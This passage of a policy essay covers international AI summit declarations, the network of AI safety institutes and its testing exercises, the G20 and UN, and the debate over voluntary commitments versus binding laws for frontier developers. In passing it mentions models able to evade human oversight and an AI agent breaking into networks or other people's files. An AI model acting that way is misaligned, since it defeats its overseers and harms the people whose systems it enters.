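Britain and the United States gave different reasons for not signing the Paris summit statement. The British government complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal with harder questions about national security. The United States gave less of an explanation. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that people widely attributed the American refusal to the statement's language on diversity and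 inclusivity. He also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted the text leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations.

A year later the United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, along with Britain, China, Russia and Iran. The text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The signatories promise very little, and mostly "take note of" or "recognize" things such as a charter on access to AI and a shared library of testing tools.

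| Text | Endorsed by | Wording on danger | Wording on what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "systems for safety testing" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Models able "to evade human oversight" | "identify thresholds" for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Mainly risks to reliable information | Wider access, and study of AI's effects on work |
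| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | "potential security aspects" | "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The wording changed markedly between the Bletchley and New Delhi texts. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of the risks was "especially urgent", while in New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of security aspects "remains important". The word "safety" appears about a dozen times in the Bletchley text but not in the New Delhi text, which also never uses "risk" or "harm". "Voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text and not at all in the Bletchley one.

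Word counts exaggerate the change a little, because the Bletchley text was just as voluntary but didn't keep repeating it. The host also has a lot of influence over the text. Each summit has largely followed its host's national priorities, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), and India wanted to talk about access and development. But the host's influence doesn't fully explain the change, since Britain and the United States signed both the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, with a change of government in each country in between. The American administration had asked for this change. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, recalled in New Delhi that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", MeriTalk reported.

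### What came of the summit promises

The most useful product of the summits is probably the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared at Seoul, and the full report followed in January 2025, in time for Paris, as the Seoul ministers had hoped. A second edition came out in February 2026.

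Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the French hosts relegated discussion of the report to a back room, and that organisations presenting companies' safety frameworks had to book hotels around the city. The report seems to have had an influence anyway. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion in July, in which policy experts said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. The remarks are anonymous, so this is only moderate evidence, but few summit documents have a comparable claim to influence.

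The other lasting product is a network of AI safety institutes. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to develop the network, which started work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member, and Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul statement, take part only through the EU.

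The network's first joint test was deliberately easy. American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same set of school maths problems to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the Americans measured 96.4 percent accuracy, the British 94.8 and the Singaporeans 89.9. After sharing their code and logs, the testers found they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract the final number. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

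The gap was larger on a test of reading comprehension, and it wasn't a mistake. The American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, but the other two teams had chosen not to.

A gap of more than nine points between competent teams is a serious problem for anyone who wants an international threshold, even though neither result shows whether Llama was dangerous. If governments agreed that a model scoring above 80 on some test of weapons knowledge needed special safeguards, two countries could test the same model honestly and get scores on opposite sides of the line.

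A later exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The work changed less than the name, as it had at AISI. In 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make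 results comparable and get a model to perform at its best, which are the problems the 2024 exercise exposed. It may prove useful because the companies that signed the Accord have promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators.

The Seoul ministers had less than nine months to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds, and the Paris statement contains none. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day at Seoul, describes countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had only stated a plan and an ambition. After Seoul, elections replaced the British and American governments that had pushed for the commitment. The French organisers also left any follow-up on companies' own Seoul promises out of the Paris programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

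Without the declarations, the safety report and the network would probably not exist in anything like their present form. Nobody had commissioned an assessment of this kind before Bletchley, and the summits set its deadlines. Some of the cooperation would have happened anyway. The American and British institutes had agreed to work together a month before Seoul, and the UN set up its own scientific panel by a separate route. Testers from Kenya and Singapore seem less likely to have joined the same exercises without the declarations. The Paris statement, by contrast, had almost no effect on safety. The big investments announced in Paris, such as €109 billion for AI in France, didn't depend on anyone signing it.

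### The American objection to global governance

In New Delhi, Kratsios called on other countries to reject global governance of AI altogether. He argued mainly that poorer countries are falling behind in using AI and will fall further behind if "bureaucracies and centralized control" slow them down. He therefore wants each country to set its own course and use the best technology available, which he calls "real AI sovereignty". In practice, this means buying American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the help on offer, including a new World Bank fund and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps.

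Before the UN's meeting on AI in July, organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group whose top priority was building their own capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

The argument is weaker on risks that cross borders. A country can't protect itself from a cyberattack by adopting AI faster if the model that enabled the attack came from somewhere else. And four months after Kratsios told other countries that American technology would secure their sovereignty, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Participants told Tanner and colleagues that many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, now want reassurance that they will keep their access.

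Pax Silica also shows that the administration is willing to make international agreements. In June it got 34 other countries to sign a joint statement in favour of growth through AI. But it objects to bodies that might make rules for American companies, especially bodies it doesn't lead.

### The G20, the United Nations and China

The United States held the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2026 and used it to promote the same view. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September and agreed on G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), in which they call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). A year earlier, under South Africa, the G20's *Chair's Statement*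 (2025) from a meeting on AI had called for a "safe, secure, trustworthy" global AI landscape, among several other adjectives. (A chair's statement needs less agreement than a text from all the members, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

The Chapel Hill meeting also produced the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). Signatories pledge, "on a voluntary basis", to invest in training workers for an economy with more AI. The published text leaves the signatory's name blank, and the promise to expand hiring seems better suited to an employer than a government. The compact contains no promise on safety, no amount of money and no date. It is only three months old, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a signatory had broken it.

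The UN has the widest membership but has so far done the least. All 193 member states could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. The UN's new scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, presented its first report at the meeting. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, but they warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

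Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026. This is a more formal step than any taken at the summits, since countries normally found international organisations by treaty. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. No Western countries and few African ones have signed, and experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. One of them pointed out that China has done more for other countries' capabilities by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

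### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to bring safety back. On 30 November Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four parts, as the Prime Minister's Office set out:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
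3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are closer to Bletchley than anything the G20 agreed in September. AISI is supposed to publish details of proposed international standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Britain also wants an international agreement on AI regulation before it writes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

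The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the plan. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". A smaller group would be easier to assemble, but without the United States it would lack the government with the most power over the leading developers.

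Incident reporting looks like the most promising of the four parts. Each country could require it under its own law, which fits what the G20 ministers said about sovereignty, and all would benefit from hearing early about a model that had broken into someone's network. A government could promise to pass on reports of serious incidents within a fixed number of days, and others could check whether it had, but no government can promise that AI will do what people want.

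Burnham has one advantage over the ministers who promised thresholds at Seoul: Britain will chair the negotiations on its own proposal for the whole year. The Seoul ministers depended on the next host, France, which had other priorities. Britain will host the G20's leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

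## The argument over voluntary commitments and binding rules

Burnham's Manchester Compact would probably be another set of voluntary promises. Yet in the week of the proposal, the prime minister told MPs that AI was at a point where "it could tip into a technology that creates significant harm" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Many people who share this worry think promises are not enough and governments should pass laws.

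A rule is binding if someone can penalise a company for breaking it, whoever wrote it. California makes each large developer write its own safety framework and can fine a company that doesn't follow it. The Accord also leaves the details to the companies, but nobody can fine them for ignoring it.

### Laws and bills on frontier models

| Law | Main duties on frontier developers | Highest penalty |
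|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce the risks of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | ₩30 million (about $20,000) |
| California's frontier-model law | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
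| New York's frontier-model law | Publish safety protocols, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

Binding rules aren't always strict. Losing one government contract would cost a large company more than South Korea's highest fine, and the South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The United States has no federal equivalent, but Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, proposed two in 2026. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require government testing of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before selling it, or pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act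 of 2026* (2026). The minimum would total $36.5 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

Warner tried to pass a shorter bill on 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

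Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill, and nobody knows how many senators would have supported it.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of the American approach make five main claims:

1. AI companies understand the technology better than anyone who might regulate them.
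2. Companies can change a promise faster than legislators can change a statute.
3. Companies have their own reasons to be safe.
4. Binding rules would cost a country its lead over its rivals.
5. Legislators can still pass a law if the promises fail.

Few people deny that developers know the most about their own models. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, praised the Accord's "robust internal controls" instead of describing a law he wanted. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, told reporters that the process should start by finding out which self-imposed rules the companies could work under, perhaps with some form of certification. A government that skips this step could easily write a bad rule, such as one requiring a test that any model can pass.

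But knowing how a model works doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set safety standards. AISI's testers have also repeatedly found faults that developers missed in their own models.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that the companies would also use their knowledge to shape a law. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening legislators into passing rules that would suit it and hurt start-ups. The danger is real, but California reduces it by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Industry influence is also at least as strong in the Accord, which Zuckerberg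 reportedly drafted.

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that statutes are slow. The Accord took about a week, whereas the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and couldn't enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. The first version predated ChatGPT and had no rules specifically for those models, and negotiators added them later.

Companies can weaken a promise just as quickly, though, and four have already weakened their pledges to pause. Legislators can also leave the details of a law to officials, who can update them without a new law. For example, the AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold above which a model is presumed to have systemic risk, and Warner's September bill would have left technical standards to the new board.

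Cruz objected that this part of the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". The department's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry reasonable. But in that case the department used broad existing powers, without a published standard for what made a model too dangerous. A new law could require such a standard and let companies appeal to a court, which would give them more protection than they have now.

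Jensen Huang made the argument from self-interest at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned," as Basu reported. Customers won't let an AI agent into their files if they expect it to break into other people's. Companies have also shown some restraint. In September OpenAI paused the training of its strongest models and, like Anthropic, promised to slow down, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". (Trump's own version of the argument was weaker. Asked why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, the president answered, "Because they're outstanding people.")

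However, a company can lose no more than it is worth. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the company were worth $2 trillion and an accident made it worthless, its shareholders would lose that amount and other people would bear any further harm. Self-interest therefore protects well against failures that drive customers away, but poorly against rare disasters. Supporters could answer that executives also care about their reputations and families, but the OpenAI executives who reportedly dismissed internal warnings presumably cared about these too.

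The argument that regulation would make America lose its lead in AI is mostly about state laws and China. In a news release quoted by Maui Now, the White House warned that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine America's ability to lead the global AI race. Huang said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and create a national security concern. The strongest form of the argument is that American safety rules won't protect anyone from a more capable Chinese model.

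A patchwork of state laws is a good reason to have one federal law rather than none. Senate negotiators were drafting such a law in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would override state AI laws, give developers a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm), and let the government block unsafe models. Senator Mark Warner also says the US does not have to choose between safety and winning the AI race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). China has binding rules on generative AI and its developers remain competitive, although those rules deal largely with content and may burden developers less than a long safety review would.

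A review would also set developers back less than it first appears. If American developers had a six-month lead over Chinese ones and had to wait an extra 45 days before releasing each model, their lead in released models would shrink by about a quarter. The delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next, because a company can train its next model while the government reviews the last. Developers would still lose some revenue and user feedback, but that can happen without a review law too, as it did to Anthropic when export controls took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

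The last claim, that Congress can still act, is legally true but doubtful in practice. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that day that work on a bill about catastrophic risk was continuing with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

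Warner objects that legislators may wait too long. In remarks prepared for a Senate speech in July, he argued that the worst national security failures often happen when people see a threat but "fail to act until after a crisis". Promises may add to the delay by giving politicians something other than a law to point to, as Johnson did on the day of the Accord. But Congress had failed to pass a comprehensive AI law for years before the Accord, so it can't be the main reason for the delay. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which may improve the chances of a bill in the new Congress, although Trump could veto it.

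### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules make four claims of their own:

1. Competition punishes a company that is more careful than its rivals.
2. Promises don't cover companies that haven't made them.
3. Outsiders can't check secret arrangements.
4. A new government can drop the arrangements its predecessor made.

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves if that lowered the value of their shares. Suppose, for example, that an extra month of testing costs a company $50 million and saves it $200 million in accidents on average, a net gain of $150 million. If a rival skips the test and uses the month to take $300 million of its business, the company that tested ends up $150 million worse off. If a law makes both companies wait, neither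 can use the month to take the other's customers, and the company again gains $150 million from testing.

Companies could also agree among themselves to wait, and OpenAI's decision to pause training shows that competition doesn't always prevent a pause. But without penalties, each company has a reason to break the agreement while the others keep it. Some developers have made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do, so they evidently feel this pressure.

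This may be why some executives want a law. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and Microsoft has called for mandatory testing. Two weeks before the companies signed, the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry was warning urgently about AI while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act.

Executives can safely ask for a law they don't expect Congress to pass, and they may change their minds if its passage looks likely. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, then told them in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". How the companies act when a bill is close to passing will be much better evidence of whether they support binding rules.

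A more obvious gap is that voluntary commitments don't cover companies that haven't signed them. ARI and the other groups object that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". Warner's September bill would have covered frontier developers whether or not they had signed any commitments, including Amazon and Microsoft if their models qualified.

Laws can also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from one with no staff or money in Europe. No American statute could recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. Binding rules would therefore close most of the gap among American developers but only part of the gap with foreign ones.

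Secrecy is a good argument against the current American testing framework, but a weaker one against voluntary commitments in general. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). But the Seoul commitments were voluntary and public, and the White House could publish its framework without a new law. Mandatory testing can also be secret. Warner's July bill would send models to the secretive National Security Agency, though it would also create a public registry of frontier models.

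The main advantage of a statute is that anyone can read it, and a court can decide what it means if a company and the government disagree.

Some arrangements end with a change of government, as Biden's order did. Companies watch closely for such changes. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported three days after the Accord that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats despite their warm welcome at the White House. A company that expects new politicians to make new demands has less reason to invest in keeping its promises to the current ones.

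Politicians can weaken laws too. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, and the US Department of Justice has joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Trump's December 2025 order also threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. Schatz and other Democrats have proposed a bill to stop the order from taking effect. Still, repealing a law usually takes a public vote by legislators, whereas the next president could stop asking the six companies about their auditors without a vote.

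### Promises as a trial for a law

Many people take a middle position, that companies should try out a rule voluntarily and legislators should then make the parts that work compulsory for everyone. Tillis's suggestion fits this, as does the Accord's remark that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. This approach lets legislators find a rule's faults before it becomes hard to change. It also gives them an answer to critics who say they don't understand the technology.

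If voluntary commitments are a trial, we should expect later ones to be more precise, and laws to borrow from them. There is some evidence of both. The companies added dates to the Accord in December. California's law requires safety frameworks like those that companies promised at Seoul, and legislators had about a dozen examples available before they passed it. The law also addresses a weakness of the Seoul promise by requiring a company that significantly changes its framework to publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

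A trial of voluntary commitments should also end, and the record on that is worse. The companies meant their 2023 promises to the White House to last until regulation replaced them. Three years later there was no federal law, and several of the same companies signed another voluntary text. Canada's voluntary code was meant as a stopgap until a bill passed, but the bill died.

The Accord has the same problem. It sets no date for deciding whether the promises have worked, and the auditors report only to each company's board, so Congress may never see the results. Opponents of a law could argue against it however the companies behave, saying that it is unnecessary if they behave well and that nobody yet knows what to require if they behave badly. Publishing summaries of the audits and setting a date for Congress to review them would make the Accord a much better trial.

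### Whether Britain should wait for an international agreement

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned to make the companies' voluntary agreements with the government legally binding, but no bill followed. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

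Britain has good reasons to wait before legislating. A company that dislikes a British law could stop giving AISI early access to its models, or release them later in Britain than elsewhere. An international agreement would make either response less likely, because the company would face similar rules in other large markets.

But Burnham's G20 summit is almost a year away, and even if it produces an agreement, Parliament would still have to pass a bill. That is slow for a prime minister who thinks AI is at a tipping point. Barker suggests that, judging by Burnham's first months in office, the timeline could change dramatically. Meanwhile, ministers are asking the public to prepare. On 2 December Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks.

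Parliament could pass a short law now that requires developers to report serious incidents and gives AISI a right to test models before their release in Britain, then amend it to match any later international agreement. The reporting duty would carry little risk, since companies already have similar duties in the EU and California. The right to test is riskier for a single country to introduce. However, the EU gave its AI Office stronger powers without an international agreement, and most leading developers still sell their models there.

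### Evidence that should change people's minds

Supporters of voluntary commitments should lose confidence in them if one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January and the White House does nothing about it. A serious incident at a developer that hadn't signed the Accord would also weaken the case for voluntary commitments, especially if the Accord's controls would probably have prevented it. The case would also be weaker if a signatory lobbied against a bill that required only what it had already promised, because this would suggest that the company valued the promise mainly for being unenforceable.

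The case for binding rules would be weaker if an auditor's findings led a company to hold back a profitable model without any official asking it to. It would also be weaker if the AI Office spent two years enforcing the AI Act and developers produced more documents but fixed no more faults. The argument that binding rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI would be much stronger than it is now if mandatory reviews delayed American models for months while equally capable Chinese ones spread freely.

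Companies that want to avoid a law therefore have a good reason to publish their auditors' findings and their own responses, including any release they cancel.
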